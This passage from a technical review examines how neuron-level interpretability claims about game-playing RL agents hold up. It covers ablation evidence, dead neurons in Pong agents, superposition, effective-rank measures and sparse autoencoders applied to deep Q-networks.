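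To validate the labels, they changed the state. When the player had 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28 was at 2.044 and the agent stuck. When the player had 14, the neuron was at −1.030 and the agent hit. These figures are presumably the sums before the ReLU, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number. But going from 20 to 14 changes the network's input, and so potentially every neuron, and any competent player would hit on 14. The test confirms that neuron 28 follows the player's total, but it doesn't show that the neuron affects the action, because the result would have been the same if the neuron had no outgoing weights.

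The published weights allow a rough version of the missing experiment. Setting neuron 28 to zero when its activity is 2.044 would lower the value of sticking by 0.76 and the value of hitting by 0.32, narrowing the gap between them by 0.44. A player who hits on 20 with no usable ace loses unless the next card is an ace. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, hitting is worth at most about −0.85, while sticking on 20 wins more often than it loses. So if the network's estimates are close to right, the gap is much larger than 0.44, and the agent would still stick. Neuron 28, which has the best-fitting label in the table, probably does not decide this hand by itself.

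Removing neuron 13, by contrast, could well change the action, even though its label fits less closely. Its activation was 2.042 when the player's total was 6, so zeroing it would shift the balance by 0.94 towards sticking. The true values of the two actions are also closer at this total, because the player has a weak hand either way.

In the landing task, neuron 5 contributes to firing the left engine. According to its formula, it is on when the lander is not slightly left of centre (between −0.25 and 0), is not tilted far one way, and either has a horizontal speed in a certain range or is well to the right. It is also on when the lander is tilted far the other way. When Jiang and colleagues moved the lander from 0.27 to −0.24, the neuron's value fell from 4.00 to −4.48 and the agent switched to the main engine. A simpler label, "right of centre", predicts the same result. Testing the lander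 at −0.30 would have been better evidence of whether the formula is right, because the neuron should switch on again there under the formula but stay off under the simpler label.

### Whether selective neurons matter more

If selective neurons are more important than unselective ones, removing them should harm performance more. Leavitt and Morcos review the evidence, including some of Morcos's own. In tests that included ablating single units, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that networks with more class-selective units generalised no better, and sometimes worse. This suggests that units with clear labels are no more important than units that are hard to label. Amjad and colleagues (2018) got the same result when they removed one unit at a time, but when they removed several together, selectivity appeared mildly useful.

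Leavitt and Morcos attribute the discrepancy to redundancy. For example, suppose "up" leads by 4 points, and two neurons that both track the ball's height each contribute 3 points to that lead. Removing either neuron leaves "up" ahead by 1, but removing both puts it behind by 2. An experimenter who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither affects the action.

In language networks the results go both ways. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), on the other hand, ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron", whose activity follows whether a text is positive or negative, and the network could still detect sentiment nearly as well. Hu, Jiang and colleagues base their doubts about selectivity as a guide to importance partly on the study by Morcos and colleagues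 and partly on a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty, which compares category selectivity in the human brain with category selectivity in artificial networks. (Ratan Murty is also an author of the paper by Hu, Jiang and colleagues.)

All of this relies on single-unit ablation, which Leavitt and Morcos consider a limited tool. Ablation shows how removing a neuron affects a network that was trained with it, but not whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. In a separate study, they penalised class selectivity during training, and the resulting networks had much less of it but performed about as well, or sometimes better. This is good evidence that networks don't need selectivity to perform well, but weaker evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way, since a network that could have learned without selective neurons may still depend on the ones it has.

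None of these networks is a game-playing agent, and the index measures selectivity for image classes, which an agent does not have. But Leavitt and Morcos describe a test that would apply to agents. If single neurons matter because of what they are selective for, ablating one should impair performance on inputs that contain its feature, in proportion to its selectivity. In Pong, ablating a neuron selective for a ball near the top of the screen should make the agent lose points mainly when the ball is there, and ablating a more selective neuron should make it lose more.

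### A Pong agent with three active neurons

Norton makes a more specific claim about what single neurons do in the Pong agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. This frozen random encoder feeds a first dense layer of 64 neurons, and a second layer of 64 leads to the policy and value outputs. After 200 million steps, one agent finished with a score of +18.8 (Pong scores run from −21 to +21) with only three of the 64 neurons in its first dense layer active.

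| Neuron | Fisher ratio | Correlation with value | Variance in value explained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 | 26.4% |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 | 7.7% |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 | 26.7% |

The Fisher ratio measures how well a neuron's activity separates the agent's actions, in this case up, down and staying put. Norton gives no formula, but the usual one divides the variance between the average activities for each action by the variance within each action. A ratio of 0.014 means that neuron 54 is about equally active whichever action the agent takes. Yet ablating it cut the score from +19.4 to +7.4, roughly the difference between winning 21 to 2 and winning 21 to 14.

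Norton resolves the puzzle by calling neuron 54 a value encoder. The policy and value outputs share the dense layers, so both depend on the three surviving neurons. In this interpretation, neurons 42 and 47 mainly support the choice of action, and neuron 54 mainly supports the estimate of future reward.

This explains how training could put information about value into neuron 54, but not why ablating the neuron lowered the score. A PPO agent's actions during play depend only on its policy output. In Norton's tests, the agent always took its most probable action, so small shifts in probability would have had no effect. The 12-point drop therefore implies that ablating neuron 54 changed the most probable action in enough states to affect the score, which means the policy uses the neuron, whatever else it does.

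A low Fisher ratio is compatible with that. Suppose an agent goes up whenever $h_1 - h_2$ is positive, where $h_1$ ranges from 5 to 15 and $h_2$ stays close to 10. The second neuron has the same average for both actions, so its Fisher ratio is zero. But it sets the threshold, and setting $h_2$ to zero would make the agent go up in every state. If $h_2$ also rose very slightly when the agent was winning, it could correlate strongly with value, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the variation. The neuron would then look like a value encoder in the table, even though its main contribution is a constant. Norton does not report neuron 54's average activity, so we can't tell whether it works this way. Replacing the neuron's activity with its average, instead of zero, would help test this.

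The evidence for the value part of the label is also weak. Neuron 42 correlates with value about as strongly as neuron 54 does (0.513), yet it is not labeled a value encoder. Norton also trained a small network to predict value from all three neurons, and it explained 99.3% of the variance. But the agent computes its value output from this layer, where the other 61 neurons are nearly silent, so some function of the three had to predict it. The result therefore doesn't show how much each neuron contributes. The best single neuron explains only 27% of the variance, which suggests that the three represent value jointly.

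Norton gives no scores for ablating neuron 42 or neuron 47 alone, so we can't tell whether the 12-point drop is large for this agent. The agent was also trained without sticky actions, a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one, and agents trained without it can be fragile. One of Norton's Breakout agents fell from 351 points to 26 when the game began repeating actions, although nearly the same number of neurons stayed active. The Pong agent might lose points after any disturbance of similar size, and a control with random disturbances would show how much of the drop is specific to neuron 54.

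### Ablating every active neuron

Norton's main experiment removes all the active neurons in the first dense layer at once. It uses six agents trained on a version of Pong that gradually introduced sticky actions.

| Encoder | Active neurons, of 64 | Normal score | Score with active neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | 5 | +14.1 | −21 |
| frozen | 7 | +18.4 | −21 |
| frozen | 11 | +18.7 | −21 |
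| trained | 64 | +14.4 | −21 |
| trained | 64 | +20.6 | −21 |
| trained | 64 | +20.5 | −21 |

Any agent that needs to see the ball will score −21 when all the active neurons in this layer are set to zero, however the information is spread over them, because every path from the screen to the policy passes through the layer. In the trained agents, the active neurons make up the entire layer. Setting them to zero leaves the next layer with only its own biases, so the policy gives the same output for every screen, and the agent repeats one action and loses every point. The same thing happens with 5 active neurons because the other 59 were already almost inactive. The drop to −21 therefore does not confirm Norton's conclusion that the frozen agents depend on a few neurons.

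The reverse test is more informative for the frozen agents than for a trained agent with 64 active neurons, where it removes nothing. In one frozen agent with three active neurons, silencing the other 61 lowered the score only from +15.2 to +14.8, so those 61 were dispensable.

Norton also ran the removal test throughout training, and takes the score of −21 at 5 million steps as a sign that the bottleneck forms before the agent learns to play. But two of the three agents were already scoring −21 at that point with all their neurons intact, so removing neurons could not have lowered their scores.

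The test gave mixed results in another game, Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a road and pressing up on every frame earns about 65% of the best score. One frozen agent scored 22.0 with its four active neurons and 21.9 without them. Another agent's score fell from 20.8 to zero without its five active neurons. A third had no active neurons and scored 21.1 from its biases alone. Measuring activity would not have shown that the first agent's neurons made almost no difference to its score.

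### What the number of live neurons measures

The frozen Pong agents had between 1 and 11 active neurons, the Breakout agents 19 to 26, and the Space Invaders agents 42. Norton concluded that the count reflects a game's complexity, roughly the number of quantities an agent has to track, but later withdrew this conclusion in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) after finding a different explanation.

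The explanation starts from how a ReLU neuron dies. If its weighted sum is negative on every screen, it outputs zero every time and receives no training signal, so ordinary training cannot bring it back. Write the encoder's output as $c + d$, where $c$ is its average over all screens and $d$ is what differs on this one. Biases aside, a neuron with weights $w$ computes $w \cdot c + w \cdot d$. Norton defines the offset as the length of $c$ divided by the typical length of $d$:

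$$\text{offset} = \frac{\lVert \text{mean} \rVert}{\sqrt{\text{total variance}}}$$

When the weights are random, the constant part $w \cdot c$ is typically larger than the varying part by about this ratio. The median offset was 27.54 in Pong, 2.90 in Breakout and 1.34 in Space Invaders. A typical new neuron in a Pong agent therefore has a sum of the same sign on nearly every screen, and if that sign is negative, the neuron is dead from the start. Large training steps may kill others later. Pong's offset is large because most of its screen is a bright, unchanging background, and it has little to do with how hard the game is to play.

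To test this, Norton trained six agents on ordinary Pong screens and six more, with the same encoders, on screens from which the average screen had been subtracted. A neuron counted as alive if its sum was positive on at least 1% of screens. At the end, 3 to 6 of 64 neurons were alive in the agents trained on ordinary screens, compared with 59 to 63 in the agents with the subtraction. By the first study's rule, which requires an average output above 0.01, the agents with the subtraction had 38 to 53 live neurons. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the encoder's output, with the screens unchanged, also affected the count. A lower offset gave 56 to 63 live neurons, and a higher one gave 2 or 3. These changes also altered the overall size of the layer's inputs, so the offset may not be the only cause. Because the game was Pong in every case, the count cannot be a measure of the game's complexity.

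The three neurons of the +18.8 agent are therefore the ones that survived, not a list of what an agent must know to play Pong. Norton found that a simple weighted sum of a frozen encoder's output could recover the positions of the ball and both paddles, with an $R^2$ between 0.832 and 0.985. So the later layers had access to more or less the whole game state, but had to process it through a handful of neurons. This makes the agent a poor place to look for neurons with one role each, and the shortage of neurons may explain neuron 54's mixed role. Whether value and action would separate more cleanly in an agent with 60 live neurons is an open question.

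The follow-up also tests whether the live neurons are the ones the agent uses. Silencing the neurons counted as alive should reduce the score to a low level fixed in advance, and silencing those counted as dead should leave the score about the same. The check passed in the first Breakout experiments and only just passed in Space Invaders. It failed at one offset level in a second set of Breakout runs, in an older experiment with a trained encoder, and in an experiment that varied the layer's width. Norton did not run it on the Pong agents with 59 to 63 live neurons, so those agents may rely on only a small part of their live neurons.

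Keeping more neurons alive did not always help, either. In Breakout, 36 to 46 neurons survived instead of 9 to 26 when Norton divided the learning rate of the first dense layer by 49, but the agents scored lower. The smaller learning rate could have slowed learning by itself, so this does not show that the extra neurons were useless. In Pong, by contrast, every agent trained with the average screen subtracted reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none of those trained on ordinary screens did so in 50 million. This experiment cannot separate the benefit of having more live neurons from the benefit of better-centred inputs.

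### Dormant neurons and pruning

Agents whose encoders are trained in the usual way have idle neurons too. A dormant neuron is one whose average output is very small compared with the others in its layer. According to Norton's review, Sokar and colleagues (2023) showed that dormant neurons accumulate in reinforcement-learning agents during training, and that resetting them helps the agents keep learning. When Sokar and Castro (2025) made the networks of value-based agents (the family that includes the DQN) four times wider, a large share of the dormant neurons were in the dense layer after the convolutions, the layer whose neurons researchers are most tempted to label. Norton did not find this concentration in PPO agents with trained encoders, but the check on which neurons the agent uses had failed in that experiment.

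A neuron with a low average activation may still be useful. A neuron that reaches 10 on one screen in 2,000 and 0 on the rest averages 0.005, so it would count as inactive under the 0.01 rule, yet it might determine the agent's action on that one screen. Other researchers have found that agents with fewer dormant neurons do not reliably play better.

Pruning, which deletes weights instead of neurons, gives stronger evidence of spare capacity in value-based agents. Norton cites Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), who gradually removed 90 to 95% of the weights during training and obtained better Atari scores. This does not mean that 5% of the neurons would have been enough, because all of them could still be in use. If pruning evenly removed 95% of the weights into a DQN's dense layer, each of the 512 neurons would still have about 157 of its 3,136 inputs. The network also adjusted to the removals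 as it trained, which a network that loses neurons after training cannot do.

These results suggest that a game may need far fewer neurons or connections than a standard network has, but not that ordinary training produces a small set of neurons with distinct functions. The trained Breakout agent that Norton studied most closely had 51 active neurons in its first dense layer, but the activity of the next layer had a participation ratio (a measure of how many independent directions the activity fills) of only 3.6. Frozen agents had 17 to 25 active neurons and ratios of about 10 to 17. The trained agent's activity filled fewer independent directions even though more of its neurons were active, as one would expect if many of them carried the same few signals.

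## Distributed representation and superposition

The number of neurons in a layer can be a poor guide to how many signals the layer carries. Many neurons may carry the same few signals, as is perhaps the case in Norton's Breakout agent, or one neuron may carry parts of several signals. Researchers use five terms for these arrangements. In the table, $x$ is the ball's height, $y$ is the closeness of an enemy, and a *feature* is any property of the input that a layer represents.

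| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed representation | many neurons jointly carry a quantity | $x$ is the sum of two neurons, and neither gives $x$ alone |
| Mixed selectivity | a neuron's activity depends on a combination of task variables | a neuron equals $xy$ |
| Polysemantic neuron | a neuron responds to several unrelated properties | a neuron is active for a high ball and also for a flashing score |
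| Redundancy | several neurons carry the same quantity, and any one would do | two neurons both equal $x$ |
| Superposition | a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap | two neurons carry $x$, $y$ and a third quantity |

### Where the terms meet

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, illustrate a distributed code with the eight bits that store a letter in a computer. No single bit identifies the letter, but one bit separates capitals from small letters. The code is distributed for the letter but not for its case, so "distributed" describes how a particular quantity is encoded, not a whole layer.

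There is no sharp boundary between redundancy and distributed representation when neurons are noisy. If ten neurons each encode the ball's height with independent errors, any one of them gives a rough estimate, but averaging all ten reduces the typical error by about two-thirds. Whether the other nine are redundant depends on how precisely the agent needs to know the height.

Redundancy can also look like a complicated joint code. Reing and colleagues give an example with five signals, each +1 or −1, of which only four patterns ever occur. In all four, the output equals the third signal, the fourth signal, and the product of the first two. If a researcher scores every subset of signals by how well its product matches the output, the product of all five scores as high as the third signal alone, so the output appears to depend on all five jointly even though the third is enough to determine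 it.

Mixed selectivity concerns what a neuron responds to, while distributed representation concerns where a quantity is stored. Nonlinear mixing can let a linear readout separate cases that it otherwise could not. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and the agent should jump when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ can pick out those two cases, however the layer rotates them, but $x + y - 2xy$ can, so a neuron that equals $xy$ is useful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rigotti and colleagues (2013) showing that nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions that a population's activity fills, which helps a linear readout classify combinations. Whether the $xy$ neuron counts as mixed or perfectly selective depends on whether the researcher's list of features includes "both at once" or only $x$ and $y$.

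Polysemantic neurons raise a similar problem, because calling a neuron polysemantic means judging that the properties it responds to are unrelated. Reing and colleagues mention neurons that respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars. They think it more likely that several features share such a neuron, but allow that the pictures might have a subtle visual feature in common. In a DQN, two screens that look unrelated can have the same expected reward, and a neuron that is active on both may simply represent that reward. People also easily see meaning where there is none. According to Shi, Li and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as in those for trained neurons.

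Shi, Li and colleagues take their definition of superposition from Prieto and colleagues (2026). The layer's activity is $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. A set of features is in superposition if every direction has a nonzero dot product with at least one other and a single decoder can recover all the values to within a chosen tolerance. This definition includes two features at 60° in a layer of two neurons, even though there are no more features than dimensions and a weighted sum of the neurons' activities recovers each value exactly. *Toy Models of Superposition* excludes this case by requiring that the matrix of the directions' dot products, $W^\top W$, have no inverse. Below, "superposition" has this stricter meaning.

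### Two quantities on two mixed neurons

Neurons can look thoroughly mixed without any superposition. The earlier example, in which one neuron carried the sum of two quantities and the other their difference, becomes a pure rotation if both are divided by $\sqrt2$:

$$h_1 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are independent and have equal variance, each neuron has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each quantity, so a selectivity test provides no basis for choosing one label over the other for either neuron. As before, weighted sums recover both quantities: $x = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $y = (h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$. The table shows the effects of two ablations when $x = 3$ and $y = 1$.

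| Ablation | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x$ recovered | $y$ recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| $h_1$ set to zero | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| direction $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ removed | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |

In general, zeroing $h_1$ changes $x$ to $(x-y)/2$ and $y$ to $(y-x)/2$, so it damages both. Removing the direction for $x$ subtracts $x/\sqrt2$ from each neuron, which sets $x$ to zero and leaves $y$ unchanged.

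The features here are not in superposition, because there are only two of them in two dimensions and the directions for $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular. Shi, Li and colleagues use the same 45° rotation to show that whether neurons are mixed depends on the choice of axes, while the angle between two feature directions does not.

Finding the direction is the difficult part. A researcher who already suspects that the layer encodes $x$ can fit a weighted sum of the neurons to $x$. Without such a guess, the layer's activity may not reveal the direction. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and vary equally, the activity has the same variance in every direction, so a method that looks for directions of high variance cannot identify the right pair of axes.

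### Three features in two dimensions

Now give the layer a third feature but no third neuron. The best arrangement for three unit vectors in a plane is to point them 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of the three feature vectors is −1/2. A decoder that computes feature $i$ as $w_i \cdot h$ therefore gets the right value minus an error, called interference, equal to half the sum of the other two values.

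Suppose the features are never negative and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 2. The three readings are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the correct values, (2, 0, 0). If feature 2 is also active, with a value of 1, the readings are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the decoder underestimates feature 1 and misses feature 2.

The information about feature 2 is still in the layer. Multiplying the readings by 2/3 gives 1, 0 and −1, and adding 1 to each, so that the smallest becomes zero, gives the correct values of 2, 1 and 0. This works as long as at most two features are active, but it needs a decoder that compares the readings with one another. When all three are active, no decoder can recover their values. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the three features are the amounts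 of red, green and blue in a color. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon pink, (1, 2/3, 2/3), have the same two-dimensional vector.

Sparse activity makes this tolerable because errors become rare. Let each feature be active independently with probability $p$. The simple ReLU decoder makes an error only when two or more features are active, which has probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. Giving features 1 and 2 a neuron each and dropping feature 3 would instead cause an error whenever feature 3 is active, which has probability $p$. At $p = 0.5$, both schemes make errors in half of all states. At $p = 0.05$, dropping feature 3 causes errors in 5% of states, compared with 0.7% for the 120° code.

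The same trade-off appears in trained networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to pass five features of varying importance through two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

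Ablation behaves differently here than in the rotated code. If only feature 2 is active, with a value of 1, removing the direction $w_1$ lowers its reading to 0.75, because $w_1$ and $w_2$ overlap. Removing a feature's direction from a superposed code generally damages the features that overlap with it. The damage can be small in a wide layer. The Welch bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, gives the lowest possible value for the largest overlap among $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions:

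$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

For three vectors in a plane this is 1/2, so no arrangement improves on spacing them 120° apart. For 1,000 features in 512 dimensions it is only about 0.03.

### Counting dimensions

Researchers often summarise a layer by the number of dimensions its activity fills. The participation ratio is one such summary. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the neurons' activity, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

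$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is $k$. Suppose $x$ has variance 9, $y$ has variance 1, and each has its own neuron. The ratio is $10^2/(81+1) = 1.22$, which is close to 1 because most of the variation is along one axis. In the rotated code, each neuron has variance 5 and the covariance between them is 4. The covariance matrix still has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so the ratio is still 1.22.

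Applying any rotation $R$ to the activations changes the covariance matrix $C$ to $RCR^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues, so the participation ratio stays the same. The ratio therefore measures dimensionality and gives no evidence on whether neurons or directions are the units. It does not count features either. For independent features of equal variance, the ratio is 2 both for three features at 120° to each other in a plane and for two features on separate neurons. The ratio of 3.6 that Norton measured in the Breakout agent is compatible with four specialised neurons, with a few signals spread over the whole layer, and with many features superposed in a small subspace.

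Studies of value-based agents more often report an effective rank. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, record the last hidden layer's activity as a matrix $\Phi$ and use its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure the size of the activity along perpendicular directions:

$$\text{srank} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

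For example, singular values of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5 give an srank of 3. Rotating the layer does not change its singular values, so srank, like the participation ratio, cannot identify the units.

Other papers use similar names for different formulas. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses a measure based on the entropy of the singular values, while *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) counts the directions needed to keep 99% of the variance. The choice of formula can matter a great deal, for example in a 100-dimensional layer whose activity averages zero and which has ten singular values of 10 and ninety of 0.1.

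| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| srank (99% of the sum of singular values) | 90 |
| entropy-based effective rank | 16 |
| directions holding 99% of the variance | 10 |
| participation ratio | 10 |

Srank is so much higher because it does not square the singular values, so many weak directions add up.

Kumar and colleagues found that DQNs trained on a fixed set of recorded Atari play often ended with an srank of only 20 to 100 out of 512, and that the agents generally played worse as the rank fell. They traced the fall to Q-learning's use of the network's own estimates as targets. When they trained on observed returns instead, the rank did not collapse. Some DQNs keep a high srank. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the srank of an ordinary DQN on a simplified Breakout rose from about 107 to about 119 out of 128 over 40 million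 steps.

A higher effective rank does not always improve play. In Freeway, an extra training objective in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) raised the effective rank and left fewer neurons dormant, yet both types of agent played worse, and one collapsed completely. The game may not need many dimensions.

### Whether a DQN needs superposition

Superposition benefits a layer when there are more useful features than dimensions and few of them are active at a time. Language models plausibly meet both conditions, since text can mention millions of things but any passage mentions only a few. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from the hypothesis that such models use superposition. Their sparse autoencoders for a language model had up to 34 million SAE features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token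 (a word or part of one). However, the researchers chose the number of SAE features, so it does not show how many features the model itself has.

An Atari game has far fewer variables. *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (Cross, Cockburn and colleagues, 2021) describes Pong fully with six numbers: the positions of the two paddles, and the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) lists seven kinds of variable for Seaquest, a submarine game, including oxygen and the number of divers. AtariARI, a benchmark that labels variables in the console's memory, covers more games, but that memory holds only 128 bytes, whereas a DQN's dense layer has 512 neurons.

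Many of these variables are also present all the time. The ball and the paddle have positions on nearly every frame of Pong, and features that are always active interfere constantly. Superposition has a further disadvantage in the dense layer, because the output layer takes a weighted sum of its neurons with no ReLU afterwards to filter out the interference before it reaches the Q-values. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) adds some evidence that agents may need few dimensions. When the researchers forced the representation through a bottleneck, performance in two tasks recovered at a small width, and extra width brought little benefit.

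The opposing argument is that a network may need more features than the game has variables, because Q-values are not weighted sums of positions and counts. In Seaquest, surfacing refills the oxygen if the player has a diver and loses a life otherwise, so the network has to combine "at the surface" with "has a diver". A game may have thousands of such combinations, each relevant on only a few frames, and superposition works best for features that are rarely relevant. The low ranks that Kumar and colleagues measured could also increase the pressure toward superposition, since an agent that uses 20 dimensions has less room for features than one that uses 512.

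These considerations apply more strongly to the convolutional layers than to the dense layer. The third convolutional layer has only 64 channels to represent whatever appears at each position. Many objects could appear there, but usually few do, and the dense layer's ReLUs can remove some of the interference. The dense layer only has to provide at most 18 weighted sums, and it can merge any combinations that have the same effect on the Q-values.

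An agent also differs from a language model because its choices determine which features occur together. In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent that represents three features in two dimensions. It chooses between two branches, S and E, then loses more reward the less accurately it reads the two features that become active. After S, features 1 and 2 never occur together, so an agent that always chooses S does best to store them along the same line. After E, they occur together half the time and interfere when stored this way. The base reward is 0 for S and 0.5 for E, but after this loss the agent gets 0 from S and −0.5 from E, so it keeps choosing S. If it chose E and relearned how to store the features, it would get 0.5.

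Shi, Han and colleagues prove that a trap of this kind requires more features than dimensions. In experiments with PPO, agents that began with different preferences developed different interference and ended up ranking the actions in opposite orders. Keeping enough training weight on the better action prevents the trap, and a DQN's memory of past frames might do this if the better action appears in it often enough. Superposition could therefore affect an agent's behaviour, though the result does not establish that Atari agents have more features than dimensions.

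Finding neurons that respond to several features would not settle whether a DQN uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which networks developed such polysemantic neurons even though they had enough neurons for every feature, because random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron. Better evidence would be a decoder that can recover more features from a DQN layer than the layer has dimensions.

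### Maps of the last hidden layer

Other researchers have studied the activity of DQN layers as a whole. Zahavy and colleagues recorded all 512 dense neurons on 120,000 states from each of Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They reduced the activity to 50 dimensions, then mapped it in two dimensions with t-SNE, as Mnih and colleagues had done for Space Invaders. They colored the map by variables such as the ball's position, looked for clusters, and followed the agent's path between them.

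In Breakout, three clusters contained the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the bricks. The agent stayed in these clusters until the tunnel was finished, then moved to clusters in which the ball was bouncing above or below the bricks. Another cluster contained states in which a bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel, and the DQN gave these the same high value as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as evidence that the layer reflects the game's dynamics as well as its pixels. In Pacman, the clusters differed mainly in how many bricks were left and in value.

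They also built an automatic version, which treats clusters as the states of a simpler game and estimates how the agent moves between them. None of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better on all of their criteria. But the procedure used the DQN's value estimate as one of its three coordinates, so differences in value between the clusters are unsurprising.

These maps cannot show whether neurons or directions are the units of computation, because both steps depend only on the geometry of the points, and rotating the 512 axes would leave every distance the same. Each map also describes a single agent, and *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to several.

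Seaquest illustrates how hard it is to tell from a cluster whether the agent uses the information it represents. States in which the agent has collected a diver form their own clusters, so the layer distinguishes them. Yet having a diver did not raise the value estimates, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. After collecting a diver, however, the agent went up for air when its oxygen ran low, while without one it stayed just below the surface. The distinction may therefore affect the choice of action without affecting the overall level of value. But the number of divers is also visible on the screen, and the clusters could partly reflect that. A more direct test would be to remove the direction that separates these clusters and check whether the agent still surfaces.

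Cross and colleagues compared DQNs with human brains. Six people each spent a total of 4.5 hours in a brain scanner playing Pong, Enduro (a driving game) and Space Invaders. The researchers ran the frames they saw through DQNs that had learned the games independently, and used the hidden layers to predict activity across the brain. In all but one participant, the DQNs predicted this activity better than several controls, including a DQN trained on a different game.

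To find out what the layers encoded in Pong, the researchers measured how much each pair of frames differed in the six game variables and in a layer's activity. If the layer encodes the variables, the two sets of differences should correlate. The correlation was 0.53 for the third convolutional layer and 0.55 for the dense layer, but only 0.058 for the raw pixels. So the later layers represent the positions and movements of the objects much more explicitly than the pixels do. This comparison also relies on distances between activity patterns, so rotating a layer's activity would not change the result.

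The DQN's hidden activity also predicted whether a person moved left or right, with an accuracy of 84.3% in Enduro, 75.0% in Pong and 67.9% in Space Invaders, compared with 50% for guessing. But Cross and colleagues trained their own decoder to make these predictions, so the result does not show that the DQN itself uses the information.

Cross and colleagues did examine single channels in one analysis, predicting brain activity separately from each of the 64 channels in the third convolutional layer. In Pong, channels with more information about the ball and paddles predicted it better. In Enduro, a channel that detects cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors for every participant, while one that detects the score display was among the worst for five of the six. The DQN may still have learned to rely on the score, even though a person can ignore it while driving. Zahavy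 and colleagues computed which pixels most affect a DQN's value estimates in several games and found that the score display was among them.

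## Sparse-autoencoder features of a deep Q-network

To test whether a Seaquest agent uses the information that it has a diver, a researcher must remove the direction that represents this information, and finding that direction requires thinking of divers first. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can search for directions without first listing candidate concepts. They developed the method mainly on language models, and DuPlessie describes the Ms. Pacman study mentioned earlier as the first to apply it to DQNs.

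### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a small language model with a hidden layer of 512 neurons, the same width as a DQN's dense layer. One of those neurons was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They wanted a larger set of directions that each had one meaning, and of which only a few were active at a time. DuPlessie's version of the method works like this:

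1. Subtract a learned bias $b$ from the layer's 512 activations, $h$.
2. The encoder, a matrix of weights, turns the result into 2,048 scores, one for each SAE feature.
3. The top-k rule keeps the 50 highest scores and sets the other 1,998 to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining score $f_i$ by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds the results to $b$.
5. Training adjusts the bias, encoder and decoder to reduce the squared difference between the layer's activity and the reconstruction. The DQN's own weights stay fixed.

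In symbols, leaving out any separate encoder bias,

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$$

Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU instead of the top-k rule and added a loss penalty that grows with the total activity of the features.

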